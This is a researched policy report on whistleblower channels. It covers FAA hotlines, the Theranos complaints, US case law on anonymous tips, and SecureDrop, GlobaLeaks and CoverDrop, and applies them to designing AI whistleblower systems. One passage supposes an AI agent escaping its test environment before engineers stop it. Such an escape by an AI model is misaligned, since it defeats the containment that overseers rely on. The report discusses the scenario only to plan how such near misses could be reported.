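Someone who asks for confidentiality can let investigators have her name or restrict it to the hotline's analyst. If she restricts it, the analyst relays the investigators' questions and her answers. This is a low-tech two-way channel in which one official knows who she is. The investigating office normally has 45 business days to submit its findings, or 180 if the report concerns suspected unapproved aircraft parts. Anyone who did not report anonymously then receives a summary of the results and instructions for an appeal.

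The whistleblower program is a separate route for aviation workers who say that their employer punished them for raising a safety concern. According to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*, the program does not accept anonymous complaints and sends people who want to stay anonymous to the hotline. The FAA investigates the safety problem and promises to keep the worker's identity from the company, and its inspectors don't reveal that they are there because of a whistleblower. But the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates the retaliation, has to tell the company who complained and what they alleged.

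Even without that disclosure, keeping confidential names on a government computer carries some risk, though less for NASA, which would have had fewer names on file. In February 2022 an FAA employee complained that someone had misused the hotline password and confidential information about complainants. The office finished its investigation and made recommendations to two parts of the agency, but its published summary doesn't include a finding on the allegation.

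### What became of 728 complaints

In late 2024, Patrick Malone of the Seattle Times examined what the whistleblower office had told Congress. His article, *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, counted 728 complaints about aircraft safety from 2020 to 2023. The FAA found violations in about 62 of them (8.5 per cent) and dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding.

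Tom Devine, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for decades, told Malone that he advises people to avoid the program. He objects that the FAA Administrator has the final word on its investigations. The office reports directly to the Administrator, though it describes itself as independent.

The FAA replied that it drops complaints that contain too little information, or that don't qualify as whistleblower claims because it sees no threat to the person's job. It said the law forbids the Administrator from blocking an investigation, and that the program had become more independent since moving out of the chief counsel's office in 2012. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the agency also said it investigates more complaints than the newspaper had claimed.

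The FAA's figures for fiscal 2022 help to explain how both sides could look at the same program and disagree. The office received 154 safety disclosures that year, and by the time it reported to Congress their status was as follows:

| Status | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| No further investigation needed | 49 |
| Sent to the hotline | 35 |
| Violation found | 15 |
| No violation found | 22 |
| Resolved through a voluntary disclosure program | 1 |
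| Investigation or review unfinished | 32 |

The 15 violations are about 10 per cent of the 154 complaints the office received, which is close to Malone's figure, but 41 per cent of the 37 cases in which investigators had decided whether there was a violation. The lower percentage counts unfinished investigations in the same way as rejected complaints. The higher one leaves out complaints that the office turned away at the start, some of which may have been true, so neither percentage shows what share of the 154 were right.

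Four of the 15 may well describe the same problem, which would mean the office had confirmed 12 separate problems. All four came from FAA employees who made almost identically worded allegations about the oversight of a passenger airline, and the office logged them on the same day.

A finding of no violation doesn't always mean the complaint was wrong. In one of the 2022 cases, a charter pilot said his employer had forced him to resign because he refused to fly in conditions below the legal minimum. The FAA found no violation, but if he was telling the truth, his refusal may have prevented the illegal flight and left inspectors with no violation to find.

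Some complaints lead to improvements even though investigators reject them, so a tally of violations would wrongly record them as failures. A whistleblower alleged that the FAA's medical office had too few staff to review certificates for pilots and controllers, and that the resulting delays put safety at risk. The FAA's *Report of Investigation* (2024) did not substantiate the allegations but recommended a review of the office's staffing. The number of medical officers rose from 52 to 78, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*. The US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, disagreed with the FAA's conclusion.

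### A complaint from Boeing's factory

In June 2024 Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Boeing, made public a complaint about the company's 737 MAX factory in Renton, near Seattle. He alleged that the factory was losing track of substandard parts and that Boeing had hidden such parts from the FAA. He feared that some of the lost parts had been installed in aircraft.

Mohawk had first used Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting program. His lawyer told Malone that Boeing took months to address his report and then gave it to the managers he was complaining about. Boeing investigated twice, reviewing documents, observing work in the factory and interviewing employees. It called his report useful but said it had found no evidence that anyone had installed defective parts, and that none of his concerns affected safety. Mohawk was still pursuing his claim with the FAA when Malone wrote.

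An FAA inspector could check part of this claim fairly easily by comparing the factory's list of rejected parts with the parts in storage. Any missing parts would support Mohawk's allegation that Boeing had lost track of them, but the comparison wouldn't show where they went. A missing part might be in a scrap bin or in an aircraft that left the factory months ago. To find out, the inspector would need an installation record, or someone would have to examine the aircraft.

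Boeing's records have not always been good enough for this. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined the inspections that should show whether a new production process can make a part correctly. Only one of seven fuselage sections for Boeing's 787 had a complete inspection of this kind. For the sections it made itself, Boeing said these inspections might have taken place, but it could not find the records. The FAA manager who oversaw 787 production had not known that Boeing was using sections without complete inspections, though an employee who knew could have told him.

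The audit also shows how much factory work FAA inspectors miss. They had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far more than the rules required. But they mostly visited during the first shift, Monday to Friday, and rarely came unannounced. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which happen only on other shifts. Inspectors also told the auditors that Boeing could change its schedule without notice. A tip that named the right shift could therefore be valuable even if the inspector still had to gather all the evidence.

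Some photographs can support a finding regardless of who supplied them. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Investigators published a photograph from the factory that showed the panel closed after a repair, with no retaining bolts in three visible places.

The FAA has also been slow with complaints that did reach it. It lets some Boeing employees carry out inspections on its behalf, and Boeing must tell the agency when one of them alleges pressure from the company. Until Boeing changed its procedures in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to pass on an allegation. It then cut this to seven days, but continued to leave out details that the FAA needed. Of 34 allegations that the DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days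 on average.

In August 2023 some FAA managers asked to let Boeing's employees resume issuing the certificates that declare new aircraft fit to fly. The managers did not know that their FAA colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on those employees.

The agency accepted all 16 of the audit's recommendations. It had already appointed a whistleblower ombudsman in August 2022 to advise its own staff. By late November 2026 the Inspector General had opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, as the agency was returning more certification powers to Boeing, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

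### What an AI version would need

A system like NASA's would suit near misses at AI companies. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and engineers stopped it before it did damage, other developers would benefit from knowing how it got out, much as TWA's pilots would have benefited from the other airline's warning. The system would be the wrong place to report that a company had hidden a failed safety test, because the regulator would need to know which company.

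The operator of an AI reporting channel would have to be a third party that both the reporters and the regulator trusted. Britain's AI Security Institute is a candidate because it can't punish anyone, but developers might be less willing to share their models with it if their employees were also sending it reports. The regulator would have to give up the right to see the original reports, preferably under a binding rule like the one that restricts the FAA.

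The system would also need experts who could tell a serious failure from a harmless one. NASA can recruit retired pilots, but frontier AI companies are too young to have produced many retired researchers. Former employees may still own shares in the company they left or now work for a competitor. The system would probably need a ban similar to NASA's ban on jobs with airlines, but one that also covered shares.

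Immunity would attract AI researchers less than it attracts pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, so a waiver is valuable to her. California's frontier AI law fines companies, and an AI researcher is more likely to fear her employer than the state. She would need protection from dismissal, or confidence that nobody could identify her.

That confidence would be hard to provide in AI, because there are so few potential reporters. Pilots sent NASA more than 6,000 reports in February 2026 alone. NASA stopped deleting the aircraft's make and model from reports in 1995, but an account of a misheard instruction could still have come from any of thousands of crews. In an AI report, the model's name would identify the developer, and a description of the test might point to a small team, even without the reporter's name.

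The operator could wait until it had several similar reports, or send each alert to every developer without saying where the problem arose. Both would make the source harder to identify, but the first would delay the warning and the second might leave it too vague to act on. It would be easier to start with engineers at the many ordinary companies that use AI agents, because thousands of people there may have seen the same failure.

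## The Theranos complaints and what an unsigned tip permits

Two recent graduates who worked at Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, reported conduct similar to hiding a failed safety test. Theranos claimed that its own machine, the Edison, could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In March 2014 Tyler Shultz wrote to New York State officials under a false name. In September 2015 Erika Cheung complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories.

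### What Shultz told New York

American laboratories have to pass proficiency tests. An outside organisation sends them samples several times a year and compares their results with those of similar laboratories. Federal rules require a laboratory to test these samples the same way it tests patients' blood.

The Wall Street Journal exposed the company's problems in *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015). In early 2014, Theranos staff split some proficiency samples and ran one part on the company's Edison machines and the other on conventional machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees said that Theranos was using Edisons for those tests on patients, but that its president, Sunny Balwani, ordered staff to report only the proficiency results from the conventional machines.

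Shultz emailed New York's public-health laboratory under the name "Colin Ramirez" and described the practice. The official who ran the laboratory's evaluation program replied that it would violate state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT cheating" (PT is proficiency testing). She referred him to the laboratory's investigators. The false name and email account gave him a simple two-way anonymous channel, since she could reply without knowing who he was.

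In April 2014 the state health department received a formal complaint about Theranos and forwarded it to CMS. Carreyrou does not name the complainant, but Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) identifies Shultz as the anonymous source and says he accused the company of ignoring failed quality-control checks. The complaint had no visible effect at CMS for 17 months.

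Shultz had also emailed Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, about the failed checks, and he quit the next day, according to Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022). That made him an obvious suspect when information later leaked. By May 2015 Balwani had identified Shultz, Cheung and a former laboratory director as the Journal's likely sources, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). People who complain internally before they write anonymously to a regulator may have narrowed the possible sources to a handful.

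### What Cheung told CMS

Cheung had processed patients' samples. According to Courthouse News, she testified that the Edison failed half the time on some tests. She also testified that when she raised the problems with Balwani in April 2014, he told her to leave them to better-qualified people. She left the company that year.

Her complaint alleged that managers had told staff to keep using the technology in 2013 and 2014 although it gave "radically different results" within a single day (Weiss, 2015, *Health Regulators Are Investigating Theranos's Blood Test Technology*). Gizmodo quoted the complaint's reference to "major stability, precision and accuracy" problems.

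Press coverage that December described the complaint's author only as a former employee. Cheung appears to have given CMS her name, which would make her report confidential rather than anonymous. She told the jury at Holmes's trial that she had filed the complaint (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Hiding her name from CMS would have gained her little by then, since Theranos already suspected her of talking to the Journal.

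### The inspection and the sanctions

CMS inspectors arrived unannounced in September 2015. The agency called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was both a periodic renewal check and a response to a complaint. CMS might have inspected the laboratory around then even if Cheung had not complained, though perhaps with less interest in the Edison.

The inspectors finished their on-site work in November and received the last documents in December. Keown (2016), in *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements*, reported that 29 per cent of the Edison's quality-control checks in October 2014 fell outside the company's own acceptable range. Groden (2016), in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*, reported that 81 patients received blood-cell results without adequate quality control over six months. In January 2016 CMS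 told Theranos that its failures in blood-cell testing put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

In *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), CMS rebutted Theranos's long reply item by item. According to one quality log, staff had finished checking a batch of material on 14 January, four days before the batch arrived. The company also submitted a validation plan that allowed more variation between repeat measurements than the version it had shown the inspectors. And it had begun using one test on patients almost 14 months before the laboratory director approved the report meant to show that the test worked.

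That March, Theranos voided all of the Edison's patient results from 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 of them. In July, CMS imposed sanctions that included revoking the laboratory's certificate. Theranos appealed and later settled. CMS agreed not to revoke the certificate and cut the fine to $30,000, and the company agreed not to run a laboratory for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*. CMS had originally proposed a fine of $10,000 a day.

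The inspection supported the New York complaint's claims about quality control but left its most striking allegation, cheating on proficiency tests, unproved. Holmes conceded at trial that the inspection report vindicated the quality-control concerns Shultz and Cheung had raised. Theranos pointed out that CMS had issued no finding of proficiency-test cheating. The company had an interest in saying so, but the CMS letter is consistent with its claim. None of the five most serious failures concerned proficiency testing, and the lesser citations on the subject were mostly about how the laboratory followed up poor or ungraded results.

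### Why inspectors could check it, and what an AI case would need

The employees named a machine, a laboratory and a time period. Laboratories must keep quality-control records and show them to inspectors, so CMS could compare those records with the company's written limits. The organisations that ran the proficiency tests also held the results Theranos had submitted, so some evidence on the cheating allegation existed outside the company.

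A comparable AI tip might allege that a developer ran its biological-weapons evaluation on a more cautious version of a model than the one it sold. The company's published report could be accurate about the version it tested and still mislead readers about the product. The following records would go a long way towards settling the matter:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Logs of every run of the evaluation, including abandoned runs | Whether the company had a worse result that it did not report |
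| Identifiers for the model files tested and released | Whether they were the same model |
| Settings, prompts and safety filters used in each run | Whether the test matched what customers could do |
| The test plan and its edit history | Whether staff changed the pass mark after seeing results |
| Drafts of the safety report, with comments | Who removed a result, and what reason they gave |
| Invoices and result files from outside testers | Whether the company's records are complete |

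A regulator could ask for a few files if a tipster gave the evaluation's internal name and the week it ran, but would have to search the whole company if the tipster wrote only that "the safety testing was faked."

Even with the files, an AI regulator would often lack a rule as clear as the one on proficiency samples. If a company ran an evaluation six times and reported the fourth result, officials would need to know what it had promised to report. The company might have a good reason for the choice, such as a software fault in the other five runs.

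Records can also disappear. A grand jury demanded a working copy of Theranos's database of patient results and quality-control data. Prosecutors received a copy they could not open, and Theranos decommissioned the system four days later. An AI regulator with a credible tip should therefore promptly order the company to preserve its logs, and test any copy it receives while the original still exists.

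### What American police can do with an anonymous tip

The US Supreme Court has considered anonymous tips mainly in cases about police searches and stops. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in a Chicago suburb received an unsigned letter whose writer accused a married couple of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida on 3 May and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car home loaded with drugs. Officers found that the husband had booked a flight for 5 May. Federal agents watched him arrive, go to a motel room registered in his wife's name and drive north with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

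The Court said that the letter alone would not have justified the warrant, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew about the drugs. But someone who knew the couple's travel plans in advance had probably learned them from the couple or from someone they trusted, and so might well know about the drugs too. The letter had wrongly predicted that the wife would fly home, but the Court required only that all the circumstances together show a "fair probability" of finding evidence.

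*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) reached the opposite result. An unknown caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old who matched the description, saw nothing suspicious, searched him and found a gun. The justices ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful, although the tip was true. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the description didn't show that the caller knew about the gun. The police needed a reason to trust the accusation itself before searching him. The Court left open whether a tip about something as dangerous as a bomb might need less support.

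In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a 911 caller gave a pickup truck's license plate number and said the truck had just run the caller off the road. Officers found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it. They found 30 pounds of marijuana. The Court upheld the stop by five votes to four. The majority found the tip reliable because the caller claimed to have witnessed the danger, reported it almost at once, and used an emergency line that can trace calls, which they thought a liar would hesitate to do. The dissenters argued that five minutes of normal driving should have weakened any suspicion that the driver was drunk.

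The police needed less evidence in *Navarette* than in *Gates* because a brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, while a warrant to search a house or car requires probable cause.

### How far this carries to inspections

Regulators usually need less evidence for a search than police do. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector generally needs a warrant if a business refuses entry. But the inspector can get one by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan. An anonymous tip with some support might satisfy the first test, and the second requires no tip.

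The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining, so an AI regulator shouldn't assume that frontier developers would qualify.

A demand for documents is even easier to justify. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency with the necessary legal power may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. Its demand must be reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. The European AI Office can also demand documents, but under different law.

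The Court's reasoning about credibility is still useful where its rules don't apply. A model's code name and the manager's name, even if correct, are like the plaid shirt because hundreds of employees may know them. A tip that correctly predicts that the next safety report will list four biology tests is more credible, since fewer people would know that in advance. It still wouldn't prove that the team had run an unlisted fifth test. To confirm that, officials would need the run logs or an outside tester's files. Authenticating a leaked file is a separate technical problem.

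The reasoning in *Navarette* applies poorly to a secure anonymous channel. The majority trusted the caller partly because the police might trace a false report, but a well-designed channel makes tracing as hard as possible. The SEC's signed form, which a lawyer keeps, restores some of the deterrent against false reports.

### The company's right to answer

A tip that justifies opening an inquiry may be of no use at a hearing. Theranos disputed the cheating allegation before any regulator had ruled on it. Its general counsel told Carreyrou that there was no proper group of similar machines to compare the Edison with, that preservatives in the samples could distort its results, and that the company therefore used an alternative procedure. An official who had read only the email from "Colin Ramirez" could not have judged that explanation, but CMS could ask for the procedure and check whether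 staff had followed it.

The agency gave Theranos ten days to respond to the January findings, extended the deadline, explained in writing why the response fell short, and then allowed ten more days before imposing sanctions. Laboratories can also appeal to an administrative law judge. A Tennessee laboratory did so in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Medicos Para La Familia* (2019), contesting a finding that it had deliberately sent proficiency samples elsewhere for analysis.

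An accused company can't ask an anonymous source how they knew, whether they saw the whole test or whether they had a grudge. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer had lost his security clearance, and with it his job, over statements by informants he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised that procedure, and stressed the importance of letting people challenge the evidence against them.

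Agencies can sometimes rely on written statements. *Richardson v. Perales* (1971) allowed officials to use reports from doctors who did not testify at a disability hearing, but the claimant knew who the doctors were and could have summoned them. Courts are stricter about hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof that it is true. Before Holmes's trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) noted in its *Order Re: Motions in Limine* that federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. California has a similar rule, so its Attorney General could not expect to prove a case with an unsigned letter.

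Criminal defendants have the strongest right to question witnesses. Holmes's lawyers cross-examined the former laboratory director for four days, then appealed because the judge had restricted questions about the director's later jobs. *Order and Amended Opinion* (Nguyen, 2025) upheld the restriction and Holmes's convictions for defrauding investors. The jury had acquitted her of the charges involving patients. The opinion also approved the use of the CMS inspection report as evidence of what Holmes knew.

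The right to reply can endanger a source, because an accusation about one omitted test casts suspicion on the few people who saw it. The regulator could instead request all the biology evaluations for that model over six months, or make the request during a routine review. The combined CMS survey similarly gave its sources some cover, although Theranos could tell from the survey's name that somebody had complained.

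Some misconduct leaves no record. If a manager tells two researchers in a corridor not to run a test, the logs will show only that nobody ran it. An anonymous tip could lead officials to interview both researchers, but officials would probably need one of the researchers to testify by name to prove that the manager gave the order.

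## SecureDrop and other anonymous submission systems

Tyler Shultz used a false name to hide his identity from New York's laboratory officials, but his email provider could still have recorded which internet connection he used. Investigators can sometimes obtain such records without the account holder knowing. Anonymous submission systems let a source send files and messages without creating such records at an outside company. The best known is SecureDrop, free software from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit. The foundation says more than 60 news outlets use it.

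The programmer Aaron Swartz developed the first version of SecureDrop in 2012, and The New Yorker launched it in May 2013. SecureDrop's developers describe the system as a response to leak investigations in which American officials no longer needed reporters to testify. In one case, the government secretly obtained records for 20 of the Associated Press's phone lines. In another, it got a warrant for a Fox News reporter's Gmail account. Prosecutors charged the alleged sources in both cases, although no journalist had named them.

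### How a file reaches the newsroom

Suppose an AI researcher has a document showing that her employer skipped a safety test. To send it to a newsroom through SecureDrop, she first downloads Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox. It sends her encrypted traffic through several computers in the Tor network, so that no single one can link her to the site she is visiting. The newsroom's SecureDrop page is an onion service, a site reachable only through Tor, so the newsroom's server never receives her computer's internet address.

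Tor does not hide that a source is using it. Her employer could notice if she connected from the office, and her internet provider could notice if she connected from home. SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* tells sources not to connect from either place or use a device their employer owns. For sensitive disclosures, it suggests buying a new computer with cash and using it in a busy cafe that the source doesn't normally visit. These precautions may put off someone who is still deciding whether to report.

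The site gives the researcher a random codename, which she uses to log in again and read any reply. Journalists see a different codename for her. The server keeps only the date and time of her latest message, so its records don't show how often she and the newsroom have talked. But if she writes down her codename, anyone who finds it can read the replies she hasn't deleted and send messages as her.

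The server encrypts a source's document on arrival and stores only the encrypted version, so someone who stole the server's disks could not read it without the newsroom's key. But because the encryption happens on the server, not on the source's computer, a hacker who already controlled the server could read the document as it came in. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, warns that readable text may also remain in the server's memory for up to 24 hours.

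In the original design, a journalist carried the encrypted file to a laptop that never went online and decrypted it there. Any malware in the file had no network connection through which to spread or send data out. Newsrooms are now replacing this arrangement with SecureDrop Workstation, which became generally available in 2024, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *RightsCon introduction to SecureDrop Workstation*. The new system uses one laptop that opens files inside isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers. It saves journalists a lot of time, but the isolation now depends on software working properly. Neither design verifies that a document is genuine.

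The newsroom owns the servers and keeps them in its own building, so anyone who wants their contents has to serve a legal order on the newsroom, which can contest it. The SecureDrop project estimates that the recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400. Staffing is the larger commitment, because the newsroom needs an administrator who knows Linux, and journalists need at least a day's training to use the system well.

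SecureDrop may eventually no longer require servers on the premises. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a design with end-to-end encryption, so only the source and the journalists could read a message. A newsroom could then rent a server from a cloud company without trusting that company with its sources' messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation planned to start building the design into SecureDrop in 2026. It has also rewritten the software that journalists use to read submissions and has begun adding a tool called Dangerzone to clean suspicious documents (*The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming*).

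### GlobaLeaks and public authorities

Newsrooms are SecureDrop's main users, but many public authorities run GlobaLeaks, another free system. GlobaLeaks lists among its users more than 10,000 public bodies in Italy, including the national anti-corruption authority, as well as Germany's Federal Office of Justice and the Danish Data Protection Authority. A source who submits a report receives a random 16-digit receipt and can use it to return and answer questions. The European AI Office's whistleblower tool also has a secure inbox where sources can answer questions.

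A GlobaLeaks source can use Tor or an ordinary browser, unless the authority requires Tor. An ordinary browser is easier, but her internet provider or employer may record that she connected to a reporting site, though they can't read what she wrote. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* calls using an ordinary browser "confidential" use. The authority may still not know her name, so an agency that adopted the software would need to explain carefully what "confidential" means.

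GlobaLeaks also leaves hidden data in files by default, such as the author's name or the time of the last edit. Its developers regard this data as part of the evidence. An AI regulator might well want to know when a company edited a test report, but the regulator would have to remove the same data before showing the file to anyone outside the agency.

In June 2026 the security company ISGroup used commercial language models to look for weaknesses in GlobaLeaks' code, then had experts check the results. Ongaro and Fiorillo (2026), in *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?*, report 29 confirmed vulnerabilities and 12 ways to overload the service. The models cost about $3,140, not counting the experts' time. One of the two most serious flaws let anyone with access to a logged-in account change its password without knowing the old one. A lesser flaw let a recipient recover an attachment that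 the system should have masked, and another let a single malicious submission lock earlier sources out of their reports.

GlobaLeaks (2026) reported that it had fixed all confirmed vulnerabilities, though ISGroup did not check the fixes. Specialists had been auditing the code since 2013, and the developers had spent the previous month strengthening it. An agency that installed such a system but neglected updates could be exposed to any attacker willing to spend a few thousand dollars on the same search.

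### Hiding messages in a news app

The Guardian took a different approach in April 2025, when it added secure messaging to its ordinary news app. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which grew out of research at the University of Cambridge. Every copy of the app sends the newspaper two encrypted messages after the reader closes it, typically following a random delay of about ten minutes. Nearly all are dummies, but when a source writes to a journalist, her message replaces one of them. All the messages are the same length, so someone watching her connection sees the same traffic as from any other reader.

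A server at the Guardian discards the dummy messages, shuffles the real ones and publishes them in batches of a fixed size. Each journalist's software downloads the whole batch but can decrypt only the messages meant for that journalist. Replies travel back in a similar way.

The app also protects a source whose phone is seized. It stores an encrypted file of the same size on every reader's phone, whether or not the reader has ever contacted a journalist. A source opens the file with a passphrase of three words chosen at random from a list of 7,776. On phones with a suitable security chip, each guess takes about a second, so trying every combination would take more than 14,000 years. These measures don't protect a source if the phone already has spyware that records the screen.

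The system carries only short texts, typically a little over 800 characters, and no files. The researcher with the document would have to make contact first and then send it another way, perhaps through SecureDrop. The Guardian's journalists wanted a faster channel for conversation because only a small technical team can open the newspaper's SecureDrop, and relaying messages takes time. They said first messages were often too vague, like "I know about a major corruption story", so the app prompts sources for context and shows them examples of good messages. An AI regulator could do the same with a simple web form that asks for the model's name, the date of the test and how the sender knows about it.

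Copying the dummy messages would be much harder. They work because many people have the Guardian's app for other reasons. If a regulator released an app for AI whistleblowers, having it on a phone would itself be suspicious. The Guardian's code is open source, so a regulator that had an app the public already uses could add the feature to it.

### What gives sources away

Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a classified report in 2017 by mailing a printed copy to The Intercept rather than using any of these systems. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) says the document arrived "completely anonymously". The Justice Department nevertheless announced her arrest six days after the outlet first asked the NSA about the report.

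According to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), officials examined the copy that the outlet had shared and saw creases, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. According to the agency's records, six people had printed the report. Investigators checked their desk computers and found that only Winner's had been used to email the outlet (Poynter, 2017). Those emails were about a podcast transcript, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. While trying to verify the document, a reporter had also told another contractor that it was postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

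SecureDrop would have removed the postmark, but the print records and the emails would still have existed. The outlet's attempts to check the document also gave investigators much of what they needed. A regulator could make the same mistake by sending a company a leaked file and asking whether it was real. Demanding the company's own copy would be safer.

Documents can also carry less obvious marks. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the date, the time and the machine. A company can give each reader a slightly different version of a sensitive memo, so that a quotation reveals whose copy it came from. Retyping the memo removes the dots but not the changed wording.

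A source's writing style can also identify her. Her employer may have years of her messages and could compare them with the tip, looking for unusual phrases, spelling or punctuation. A match would not prove she wrote the tip, but her employer might act on it anyway. She could disguise her style by having a language model rewrite the tip. If she works for an AI company, she should avoid using that company's model, since the company might log the request.

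### How details narrow the list of suspects

Imagine that an AI company has decided to skip a safety test. About 2,000 employees could know this, 40 of them opened the document that records the decision, and six attended the meeting it describes. The anonymity set depends on how much the source reveals:

| What the tip contains | Possible senders | What an investigator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a safety test this year | 2,000 | Ask about every test planned that year |
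| The test's name and a sentence from the document | 40 | Demand that document and its edit history |
| A manager's remark at the meeting | 6 | Ask the people in the room about the remark |

If the company picked a name at random, its chance of being right would rise from one in 2,000 to one in 40 and then to one in six. Two details together can narrow the list of possible sources more than either alone. If only four of the six people at the meeting later opened the document, a tip that included both the quotation and the remark would narrow the list to those four.

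If one of the six had argued against skipping the test, managers would probably suspect her first, much as Winner's emails set her apart from five other people. But the source could be someone outside the meeting who heard about the remark over lunch, or who read the document on a colleague's screen without appearing in the access log. In that case, all six would face suspicion for a disclosure none of them made.

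The source can protect herself by deleting details. Without the manager's remark, there are 40 possible senders again, and without the test's name and the quotation, there are 2,000. But the investigator then has only a general accusation, with no particular document to ask for, and the tip is less believable. Proving that a source is an insider without revealing which one is a separate problem.

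A regulator can reduce this trade-off by including the document the source named in a broader demand for records. A newspaper can't demand records this way, so it would need her to supply more of the evidence. She could also begin with the vague version and add details only after asking how officials would use them, which makes sense because she can't take a detail back once she has sent it.

### When the recipient is a government

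SecureDrop's developers assume that the organisation running it will resist any demand to unmask a source. A government agency can't always promise that, because prosecutors or another regulator may be entitled to see its files, and a company the agency takes to court may ask for the original tip. The agency can't reveal a name it never learned, but it may have to hand over the message, which could include details that only a few people knew.

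Public-records laws create a similar risk. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, including lawyers for a company accused in a tip. The law exempts trade secrets and certain law-enforcement records that could reveal a confidential source. But officials would still have to decide which passages to black out, and if they don't know who the source is, they may not recognise a detail that identifies her. Agencies may also have less freedom to delete old messages, because they generally have to follow rules on preserving records. SecureDrop encourages journalists to clear the server regularly, and GlobaLeaks deletes reports after 90 days by default.

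Some sources will not trust the state however good the software is. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) reports that American government workers have become more afraid of retribution for talking to journalists. An AI researcher may also distrust a government that buys her employer's models. Newspapers can't offer complete safety either. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a Washington Post reporter who covered the federal workforce, and took her phone and two laptops. For sources who distrust officials, an AI regulator could also accept tips through lawyers or a charity.

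Any channel open to strangers will also receive malware. Barton Gellman, an American reporter who ran his own SecureDrop, confirmed four cases, including one hidden in a supposed list of stolen credit card numbers. An AI regulator would be an attractive target because it may hold several developers' confidential safety reports. Its staff should open tips on equipment that has no connection to the systems that store those reports.

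Gellman received more than 500 messages in 20 months, according to the Tow Center's *Categories of Submission*, part of a 2016 study of American and Canadian newsrooms. Fewer than a tenth of his contacts sent useful information, and only three sent something significant. About 20 offered elaborate and implausible theories. Another contact sent forged documents under a well-planned false identity, which took Gellman some time to expose. At The New Yorker, more than half of the early submissions were fiction or poetry.

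Journalists at nine of the ten organisations in the study still found SecureDrop generally valuable, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to SecureDrop*. At most of the organisations, four or fewer reporters checked the inbox, typically three times a week. Gellman's 500 messages come to about 25 a month, which one person can read. One editor thought SecureDrop's inconvenience kept out people who weren't serious, so a regulator with a simpler form should probably expect more junk than these newsrooms received.

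### Trade secrets and dangerous details

AI companies can reasonably object that a channel that lets an employee secretly report a skipped test also lets her send out trade secrets, such as a training method valuable to competitors. She might also include hazardous information with good intentions, for example by attaching a model's instructions for making a dangerous virus as proof that the model had given them. The regulator would then hold a collection of material that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal.

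Bullock and Arnold (2025) addressed the trade-secret concern in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, their response to a draft of California's frontier AI report. They proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with set procedures for receiving, processing and sharing disclosures. They argue that employees will make disclosures anyway, and that without such an office nobody may be clearly responsible for keeping the information safe. A company should prefer that its secrets go to trained staff rather than to whichever official opens the email.

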